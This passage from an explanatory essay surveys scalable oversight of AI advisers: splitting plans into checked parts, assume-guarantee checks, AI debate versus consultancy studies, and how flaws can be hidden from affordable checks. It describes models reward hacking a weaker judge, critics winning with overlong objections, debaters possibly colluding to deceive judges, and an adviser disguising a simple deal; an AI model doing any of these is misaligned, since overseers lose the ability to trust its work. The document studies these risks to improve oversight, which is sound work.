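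If the estimates share a mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate, their errors may all go in the same direction and no longer cancel out when the estimates are added. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of this problem in AI safety research, where correlated uncertainties across many results make it hard to combine judgements of each result into one verdict.

### What judges miss when they see one step

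The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early trial of factored cognition with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about the review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with subclaims and quotations to support the claim. Another expert chose quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

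In Ought's trial on 49 claims, the method gave the right answer 55% of the time when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument also included subclaims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and the trial was too small to show that the subclaims helped. With subclaims, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

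With a different pass mark, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the political statements and his excitement that the film was spreading, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out this gap because they could reply only with quotations.

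Splitting a question into parts can leave out the question itself. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts, answer them, and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. On questions that were hard for the model, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for fact-finding, 25 for understanding long texts and 18 for expert-level problems. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Each figure is based on about 30 questions at most, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The researchers suspect that the model divided up the subject matter of each conversation and left out the question of whether an AI was deceiving anyone. The overseer of the four contracts made the same mistake, asking eight questions but not whether the client needed four contracts.

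Splitting up the evidence has mixed results too. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four AI judges that often took a side when the evidence conflicted. Making them first list the evidence for and against the claim corrected at most about half of those verdicts. In one count, this step removed 17 one-sided verdicts but also led the judges to find a conflict without justification in 11 other cases.

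More checks of the same kind would not reveal the markup. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements from a list of 100. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of picking it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and every extra check gives a good schedule another chance to fail by mistake. This calculation also assumes that the bad schedule breaks at least one requirement, but the package breaks none if the requirement is that no contract costs the client more than 1.00.

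Zhang and colleagues also show when small checks are worthwhile. Each one must be enough easier than a single check of the whole plan to make up for dividing effort among more checks and for the extra chances of a mistake. The researchers have not yet measured this with people.

### Carrying totals and checking the net effect

The simplest repair is for each assistant to pass a running total to the next. The client's loss is then 0.81 after the first contract and 1.62 after the second, so a limit of 1.00 for the whole plan stops the package at the second contract. The assistants can also add up payoffs. Once they have added the index, the bought put and the sold call, the running payoff is 110 at every index value, which reveals the deposit. But if the adviser lists the strike-80 put second, the running payoff is never constant, and the overseer has to recognise the deposit in the final formula,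 110 − max(80 − S, 0).

Keeping a running total forces the assistants to work one after another, and a mistake by one carries over to those after it. The overseer must also decide in advance what to add up. A total of money won't show that one step lets an agent read client records and another lets it send email, which together allow it to leak the records.

The overseer can also ask separately about the net effect, meaning what the client pays in total and what the client gets. Christiano and colleagues do this in an example about choosing between two transit system designs, where comparing the total cost is its own subquestion. For the package, the answer is one price and one payoff formula, which the overseer can compare with a deposit and a sold put. For a long plan in prose, though, working out the net effect may be as hard as answering the original question.

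Some AI systems already check the whole as well as the parts. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a mathematical research system in which some AI agents review the sections of a proof and others then read all of it, because individually plausible sections may define a term differently or together miss a case. One concrete fatal flaw is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve of it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a text supports a claim, first in pieces and then as a whole. In its example, a claim about a free trial depends on three statements about what the trial covers, who is eligible and how long an extension lasts. The final judge rereads the full text and uses the earlier results only as hints about where to look.

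### Dividing the questions instead of the plan

When a plan is short enough to read but the list of questions about it is long, an overseer can show every judge the whole plan and divide only the questions among them. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested this on work that experts had already graded. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

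On a research project with 116 grading criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 when it judged all of them at once and 0.79 when separate copies judged smaller groups. A single copy with the same total compute still scored 0.60. Groups of 32 criteria scored 0.86, while judging one criterion at a time scored 0.73 and used about 23 times as much input text. Dividing the list helped little or not at all when the judge could already handle all of it. On 22 standard questions about clinical trials, it helped the weaker Haiku 4.5 but not the stronger models.

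A judge who sees all four contracts might notice that together they amount to a deposit, but someone still has to put "Could the client get the same payoff more simply?" on the list of questions.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers have long had to verify programs too large to check in one piece. They give each function an assumption, which must hold before it runs, and a guarantee, which holds afterwards. To check a function, they show that it meets the assumptions of the functions it calls, and they rely on those functions' guarantees. *FM-Agent* (2026) explains that the separate proofs then combine into a proof about the whole system.

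The overseer could ask the assistants for the same kind of statement about the contracts:

| Contract | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Index, bought | Pays S | None |
| Put, strike 110, bought | Pays max(110 − S, 0) | Its seller is solvent |
| Call, strike 110, sold | Costs max(S − 110, 0) | None |

The guarantees add up to 110, and one assumption is left over, so the overseer finds both the deposit and how it differs from a real one. This depends on the assistants writing strong enough guarantees. For example, "the put never pays less than zero" is true, but it is too weak for anyone to derive the 110 from it.

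In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models supply the missing assumptions and guarantees for programs of two to five functions. The models often wrote guarantees that didn't fit together. On chains of functions, the strongest model succeeded on only 2% of programs within eight attempts, while models had scored over 58% on earlier tests with single functions. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how one slightly weak guarantee can fail to meet the next function's assumption and break the whole chain, even though every part looks reasonable.

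That drop exaggerates how hard it is to combine parts, because models in the main single-function test had to supply only missing hints inside a function, not the guarantees themselves. The models are also old. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that newer models raised the best score on that single-function test from about 68% to 89%. In *ConVer* (2026), models wrote guarantees for C programs and a verification tool checked them. This succeeded on 82–96% of 45 programs, depending on the model, and on 46–62% of a harder set. The connections still need their own check, though. Among GPT-6-Luna's first proofs in which a solver had confirmed every assumed claim, Wang and colleagues found that 14.3% still contained a false connecting step.

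Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, let models write the assumptions and guarantees in ordinary language, which is closer to what an overseer of a business plan would have. Three models looked for memory errors in C programs, either by reading the whole program or by checking it function by function. Checking function by function reduced missed errors from 301 to 216 but raised false alarms from 863 to 948. Nearly all of the improvement came from a compressed version of Qwen3.5, whose missed errors fell from 218 to 97. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 18 to 6, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 65 to 113. Li and Song caution that a mistake in one function's summary can spread to every function that relies on it.

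### Cutting the plan in different places

The adviser's own division of the plan is the most likely to hide something, so the overseer can try others. If the overseer pairs the index with the sold call and the two puts with each other, each pair costs the client 1.62 too much, which exceeds the tolerance of 1.00. This division reveals the overcharge but not the deposit. Separating the strike-80 put from the other three contracts reveals both.

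Checking every group takes far more work as the number of contracts grows. Four contracts form 11 groups of two or more, but 20 form more than a million. Checking only small groups also fails if the adviser uses more contracts. Spread over 40 contracts, the same markup is about 0.08 each, so a group would need 13 contracts before its overcharge exceeded 1.00.

The overseer can save work by grouping parts that depend on the same thing, since those are the ones whose effects can cancel. All four of the client's contracts depend on the same index on the same day, so this rule groups them immediately. It would miss a connection the contracts don't mention, such as two option sellers that belong to the same bank and would go bankrupt together.

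## Does a debate between two AIs help a judge see the simpler plan?

An overseer who doesn't know which contracts to group can give another AI a reason to look for the group that reveals the simpler plan. In a debate, two AIs argue before a weaker judge and only one can win, so the adviser's opponent gains by exposing what the adviser left out. In the client's case, the opponent would name the deposit and the sold put.

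### Alaska or Bali

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions that people can't judge unaided. Both AIs see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

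"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of asking two AIs where to go on holiday. The first answers "Alaska", but from that answer alone the judge can't tell whether there is a better destination. The second answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI sees no reply that would change the judge's mind. If the judge can rank any two destinations and both AIs play perfectly, the first AI can win only by naming the best destination, since its opponent would otherwise name a better one. An adviser trained this way would lose the debate if it proposed the four contracts to a client who could sell the put directly.

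Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test. They worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, or may not understand the arguments.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random. With debate, it was right 88.9% of the time if the program arguing for a wrong digit had to commit to that digit in advance, but only 74.4% if that program could change its answer. An overseer should therefore make the adviser fix its payoff formula and its list of relevant outcomes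 before the critic speaks.

### What perfect players could prove to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much debate could achieve in an idealised version. The judge is an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, and the AIs have unlimited computing power. Suppose the critic claims that the adviser's plan has a simpler equivalent. The claim has the form

there is a plan y such that, for every circumstance s, H(y, s) = 1

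where H returns 1 if y is simpler than the adviser's plan and gives the same outcomes in circumstance s. The critic chooses y, and then the adviser chooses s. If y really is a simpler equivalent, no choice of s can save the adviser. If the plan has no simpler equivalent, the adviser can refute any y with one counterexample. Either way, the judge works out the outcomes in a single circumstance, even if there are far too many to try.

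Longer debates correspond to claims with more alternations, of the form "there is a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement", and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such claims cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows from a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating claim of this kind, with a polynomial-time H at the end. One AI makes the "there is" choices and the other makes the "for every" choices, and whichever is on the true side always has a winning move. A judge who can only check evidence from one AI is limited to NP.

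For example, one AI might state how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If its opponent disagrees, the first AI must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about 30 such steps, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

The same method works badly if the AIs disagree about the value of the four contracts. Halving the list twice leaves one contract, whose markup is too small for the judge to detect reliably. The theorem, however, assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. The critic would do better to argue about the whole package, because the judge can then decide by adding up payoffs.

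The original result also assumed that the honest AI could simulate other AI systems for an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest AI needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

### The critic names the deposit

Suppose the overseer asks whether the client should pay 100 for the package. The adviser points out that the package pays 110 whenever the index ends at 80 or above, and that it includes a put to protect the client. The critic replies that the package is equivalent to a deposit paying 110 and one sold put with a strike of 80. The client could sell that put for 8.00, deposit 108.00, and end the year with 3.40 more than with the package.

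The judge knows nothing about put–call parity but can add. At index values of 60, 100 and 130, the four contracts pay 90, 110 and 110, as the critic's description predicts. But a different description predicts the same three numbers:

| Index at the end of the year | Four contracts | 110 less one sold put, strike 80 | 110 less two sold puts, strike 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
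| 130 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| *75* | *105* | *105* | *110* |
| *0* | *30* | *30* | *−30* |

The first three rows prove only that the critic's description is right at those index values. If the critic chose the values, they are also weak evidence about the other rows, because the critic can avoid values where its claim fails. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI said.

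Letting the adviser reply fills part of this gap. If the critic had described the package as 110 less two sold puts, the adviser could have won by asking the judge to try an index value of 0. If a capable adviser with a motive to win can't name a value at which the critic's description fails, the critic is probably right. But the adviser's silence is weak evidence if both AIs have the same blind spot or are working together.

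The rest of the argument would be about prices and access. The adviser might say that the client can't sell a put for 8.00, an objection like the one about the late passport. The critic could answer with the exchange's quoted price, and the adviser with the terms of the client's account. The judge can read both documents, and if the account doesn't allow the client to sell options, the critic's alternative isn't available. The judge also can't tell from adding up payoffs whether the seller of the strike-110 put will pay, or whether this client should be selling puts at all. The answer to that last question depends on how much risk the client wants, whatever the value of the index.

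### When only the adviser speaks

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues alone and the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time. This setup imitates the worst case of training an AI on human approval, in which people can't tell a true answer from a convincing one. An overseer who asks the adviser about the four contracts and hears from nobody else is in a consultancy.

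Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read, relying on arguments and short quotations from people who had. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help, and AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

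In both studies, the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote, whereas the client's overseer has all four contracts and lacks only the idea of combining them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, including some in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but where nothing was hidden, it was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer. When they let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge found wrong choices as convincing as right ones.

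### Judges much weaker than the debaters

Debate is supposed to help when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but the gap in ability may become too large for it to work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. They treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, and rated models from early 2025 and before in both roles. Encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

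Even so, they estimate that nested oversight through debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time when the AI under supervision is 400 points above the original overseer. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which can then check a stronger one still, and every check must succeed. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and the estimate falls towards 50% as the gap widens. At the 400-point gap, success rates in three other oversight games were between 9.4% and 13.5%. These lower rates don't show that debate is safer, because a player acting at random almost never wins the other games.

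The 51.7% is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each set of debates used 20 questions. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. The stronger model never had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, so consultancy was a stronger baseline than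 in most earlier studies.

The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
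|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. The judges in the last two rows tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Their critics also had no real advantage over them, so we can't tell from these five pairs of models which condition matters more.

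Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A critic of a program can give an input on which the program fails, just as a critic of an investment can give an index value at which the investment loses money. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant was less effective than adding a critic, so extra computing alone does not explain the benefit.

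Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. They could matter more in a debate about the four contracts. A programming problem contains everything needed to judge the answer, but the adviser may know something about the client's account that the critic doesn't.

### People judging unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. Its 507 participants, divided among five conditions, each judged a claim about one of ten little-known developments in science and technology. In the main debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

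The comparison between the two conditions is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. With groups that small, a final difference of nine points could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

However, a larger set of judgments also favors debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on claims about COVID-19. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. When a person started with the right answer and the consultancy's single adviser argued for the wrong one, the person gave up the right answer about half the time.

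Having several judges helped in the study by Carro and colleagues. When people's answers were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges running on the same model, discussion mainly moved the minority towards the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. An overseer with several judges should therefore collect their votes before they talk to each other.

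AI judges that saw only the debate had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start with a true or false belief about the topic. With those instructions, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title is too sweeping, since some of the weaker models did correct their judgments.

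### Do the tasks explain the disagreement?

A debate probably helps more when the judge can check the AIs' claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. But if two AIs disagree about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the judge can't test either claim from the debate and has to remember the answer or decide which AI sounds more believable.

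The larger AI judges often remembered the answers. Without an assigned belief, they were right 85–93% of the time before the debate, so it had little room to improve their accuracy, and debaters could talk them out of a correct answer. Most people didn't know the answers, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The critic in the programming study was also free to agree, so its disagreement was a sign that something was wrong, whereas the researchers assigned each debater a side in the study of unfamiliar facts.

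But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the programming problems alone produced one clear gain and two null results with different pairs of models. Neither study gave its judges both kinds of task. The comparisons also differ, since Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, while the figures above for AI judges compare answers before and after a debate. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate did no worse than a single adviser, with 79% accuracy after debate and 77% after consultancy.

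In this respect, a debate about the four contracts is more like one about a program, because the judge can work out the payoffs from the contracts and look up the put's price. A debate about a plan whose benefits depend on how a supplier or a regulator will react is more like one about the unfamiliar facts.

### A critic that learns to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but none of the experiments described so far trained an AI on the outcomes of its debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model trained by presenting solutions to the judge without a debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model was learning to exploit the judge's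 mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also play a critic, which won when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model exploited it sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this.

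The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. An overseer relying on such a critic would reject honest plans along with disguised ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a word limit could also keep the critic from explaining the simpler plan. The critic can name a deposit and a sold put in a few words, but it may need more than 150 to describe the simple version of a 40-step procedure.

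### The alternative that someone has to invent

None of these experiments gave the judge an elaborate plan with a known simpler equivalent. In most, the researchers supplied two answers, one of them right. That would be like giving the critic the deposit and the sold put and asking the judge to choose. The critics of programs and mathematical solutions had to find mistakes themselves but didn't have to write a better program or solution.

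The critic of a disguised plan has to find a better one. If it doesn't know about put–call parity, it may not see that the plan is equivalent to a deposit, and may agree with the adviser. The judge may then be more confident in the plan than without a critic, even though the critic's failure to find a simpler plan doesn't rule one out.

The judge's task is also different because no choice between the package and a plain deposit is right for every client, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them. The critic can make the trade-off between return and risk clear, but debate does not correct a judge who is too impressed by a high headline rate. Irving and colleagues' holiday example assumes that the judge can already rank any two destinations.

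The overseer can make part of this task more like checking a program by requiring the critic to name an available alternative that dominates the plan, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. The adviser would then have to name a circumstance in which the alternative is worse, and the judge would work out both outcomes in that circumstance, without having to weigh cost against risk. This rule does not help with a plan that has a small real benefit and a large hidden risk, because there may be no alternative that dominates it.

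Vokata's structured notes would suit a direct test, because she found better portfolios for thousands of them and none for many others. Judges could assess each note after hearing from the adviser alone, from the adviser and a critic who had been given any better portfolio Vokata had found, or from the adviser and a critic who had to search for one. If only the critic who had been given the portfolio helped, the difficulty would be finding the simpler plan. If neither critic helped, the judges would be failing to recognise it.

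## Can a plan hide a flaw that no affordable check would find?

A critic in a debate can expose a flaw only if it can find one, and some flaws may take even a powerful computer far too long to find, even when every detail of the plan is public. Computer scientists have described two kinds. A seller can hide bad assets among thousands of pooled investments, and a debater can hide a false step in a long argument. Both results depend on unproved assumptions about which computations take too long, and both have led researchers to propose limits on what a proposer may submit.

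### Overloading a few pools

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a bank that sells collateralized debt obligations, products whose payments depend on a pool of loans. The bank's loans fall into many classes, such as mortgages in one area to borrowers with similar credit scores. In the simplest version of the model, a loan in a good class has a 50% chance of defaulting, and a loan in a bad class always defaults. Each product pays a fixed amount unless the defaults in its pool exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing. The bank knows which classes are bad. Buyers know only roughly how many are bad, but they can see which loans are in each pool.

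Pooling should protect the buyers by making the number of defaults predictable. In a pool of 10,000 good loans, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of only 50. A threshold of 5,150 defaults is three standard deviations above the average, so the product fails about one time in 740.

The same narrow spread makes the product fragile. If 600 of the 10,000 loans are bad, the expected number of defaults rises to 600 + 9,400 ÷ 2 = 5,300, and the product almost always fails. For a pool of D loans, the standard deviation is √D / 2, so a small multiple of √D bad loans is enough to ruin it. In a large pool, that is a small share:

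| Loans in the pool (D) | Average defaults if all are good | Threshold | Bad loans that make failure almost certain (6√D) | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 60 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,150 | 600 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 501,500 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

A dishonest bank therefore concentrates its bad loans in a few pools and leaves the others slightly better than buyers expect. Suppose it has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each, and 50 of the classes are bad. It makes 1,000 pools, each with 100 loans from different classes. If it assigns the loans at random, about 4 of the 1,000 products fail. If it puts one loan from every bad class into each of 100 pools, about 100 products fail, although the bank has sold the same loans.

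### Searching for the overloaded pools

A buyer can detect this without knowing which classes are bad. In a random arrangement, it is almost impossible for any 50 classes to be concentrated in the same 100 pools. If the buyer finds such a group, the bank has almost certainly tampered with the pools, and if no such group exists, the bank hasn't tampered in this way. A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every group of 50 classes, but there are about 10⁸⁵ of them.

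In this small market, the buyer can look for overloaded pools by counting the classes each pair of pools shares. Two honest pools share about 10 of their 100 classes, while two overloaded ones share at least 50. This shortcut fails with larger pools. Suppose there are 100,000 classes, 5,000 of them bad, and 1,000 pools of 10,000 loans. An honest pool has about 500 bad loans, and the bank can overload it by swapping in another 600. Two overloaded pools share about 1,076 classes on average, compared with 1,000 for two honest ones. Among the half a million pairs of pools, about 2,000 honest pairs would share at least that many by chance.

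Better tests exist, but Arora and colleagues choose the sizes in their model so that none of the tests they know would work. They picture the market as a network, with a point for each class and each pool and a line wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. The overloaded pools and the bad classes then form a group with unusually many lines between them. Detecting such a group hidden in an otherwise random network is called the planted dense subgraph problem. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it for their sizes. If they are right, no practical test can reliably tell the rigged pools from random ones.

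Their formulas also give the cost to buyers. The table is for a market with 25 classes for every pool and 10,000 loans in each pool, and it ignores constant and slowly growing factors. The unit is the loss that n bad classes would cause if the bank sold the loans individually.

| What the bank sells | Loss with random pools | Loss with overloaded pools |
|---|---|---|
| Individual loans | n | n |
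| Products that pay all or nothing | n / 4 | 5n |
| Products that pay gradually less after the threshold | n / 400 | n / 20 |

With all-or-nothing products, a buyer who can't check the pools may do much worse than one who buys the loans directly. Overloading also makes gradual products worse, which are more common in practice, but their buyers still lose less than they would on individual loans. The bank usually keeps the part of a gradual product that takes the first losses. In the model, this doesn't deter it from choosing bad loans, although many investors hoped it would.

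An honest bank also loses money, because buyers who can't rule out tampering offer less. In one example, a bank needs cash and so values a dollar of loans at 90 cents. If it sells nothing, it loses 9% of what the whole portfolio would be worth with no bad loans. The loss falls to 6.2% if it sells the loans directly, 2.3% if it sells pools that buyers can check, and 8.5% if it sells pools that they can't. The bank would like to prove that it hasn't tampered, but nobody knows a short way to prove that a network contains no unusually dense group.

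Waiting for the results may help. In the simplest model, all the loans in bad classes default, so the buyer can identify those classes afterwards. But if good classes default at rates between 20% and 80% and bad ones at rates between 50% and 80%, many good classes look bad afterwards, and the buyer may still be unable to find the overloaded group. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says buyers can't prove tampering even after they lose money, but the paper claims this only for some versions of its model.

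### Is the search really that hard?

In a comment on the CITP post, Keith Irwin objected that Arora and colleagues had not tested any real products. A search that becomes impractical as a market grows may still be feasible at the sizes banks use, and a buyer might need only an approximate answer. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the paper, agreed that they had not studied real products closely. He added that buyers usually ran simple simulations, which would miss the trap even where a better algorithm could find it.

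Barak also corrected a common misunderstanding about the buyer's problem. The post calls it NP-complete, but NP-completeness describes only the hardest cases, and a bank needs the typical case to be hard. The paper therefore makes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that the search is hard on the kind of random network the bank would produce.

The best-studied problem of this type is the planted clique. In a random network of n points, each pair has a 50% chance of being linked. Someone then picks k points and links all of them to each other. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, explain that the largest fully linked group to arise by chance has about 2 log₂ n points. In a network of a million points, that is about 40, so an exhaustive search could recognise a planted group that is only slightly larger than 40.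 The known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be proportional to √n, which is 1,000 in this network.

Kunisky and Mao reduced the proportion with a method that finds a group of about 332 points in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. The best earlier method of similar speed needed a group of about 607. They can find still smaller groups, but this takes longer. For about 76 points, their bound on the running time is n^4.2, or 10²⁵ steps. That is polynomial but hardly practical, so an overseer can be unable to find a flaw even when the assumption about polynomial time doesn't rule out finding it.

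In September 2026, researchers knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for finding groups that grow more slowly than √n. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, 2026) describes a similar conjecture for groups with two sides, where every point on one side links to every point on the other. These groups more closely resemble the bank's classes and pools, though the bank's group has fewer links. The evidence for these conjectures is that several broad families of algorithms provably fail on these problems, and that an efficient method for some dense subgraph problems would also solve the planted clique problem. This evidence doesn't rule out a new kind of algorithm.

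The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month later did not provide one, since the new 3-SAT algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. Arora and colleagues also did not derive their assumption about dense subgraphs from that hypothesis. But the main reason to believe the assumption is that many people have looked for an algorithm and failed, and the same was true of the hypothesis for 27 years. A bank that hides bad loans this way is betting that nobody will find a better search algorithm before the loans mature.

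Cryptography offers more extreme examples, though they rest on its own assumptions. Arora and colleagues describe a contract that pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of a factor of a given 1,000-digit number. The seller made that number by multiplying two smaller ones, so the seller knows those factors.

### Pools that the bank can't overload

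Buyers who can't check an arbitrary arrangement can refuse to accept one. Arora and colleagues briefly suggest products with a different payoff formula, under which a bank could shift the payoff only by adding far more bad loans. The overloaded group would then be dense enough for known algorithms to find. They leave the details to a later paper.

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) instead fixes the network in advance. A regulator or the buyers specify which positions in the network belong to which pools, and the bank decides only which asset goes in each position. The buyer has to check that the bank used the specified network, but this is easy, and there is no need to search for a dense group because a proof shows that this network has none.

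The network is an expander, meaning that any small set of assets reaches nearly as many different pools as possible. Suppose each asset counts towards 20 pools and the bank has 50 bad assets. They fill 1,000 places, enough to put all 50 into each of 20 pools. But if any 50 assets must reach at least 950 different pools, at most 50 of the 1,000 places can be in a pool that already has a bad asset. Putting all 50 bad assets into one pool uses 49 of those 50 places, so the bank can do this to only one pool instead of 20.

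The paper's construction cannot yet achieve such numbers. For 100,000 assets and 10,000 pools, its formula gives no guarantee if each asset counts towards only 20 pools. Most random networks would be better expanders, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify that a particular one is.

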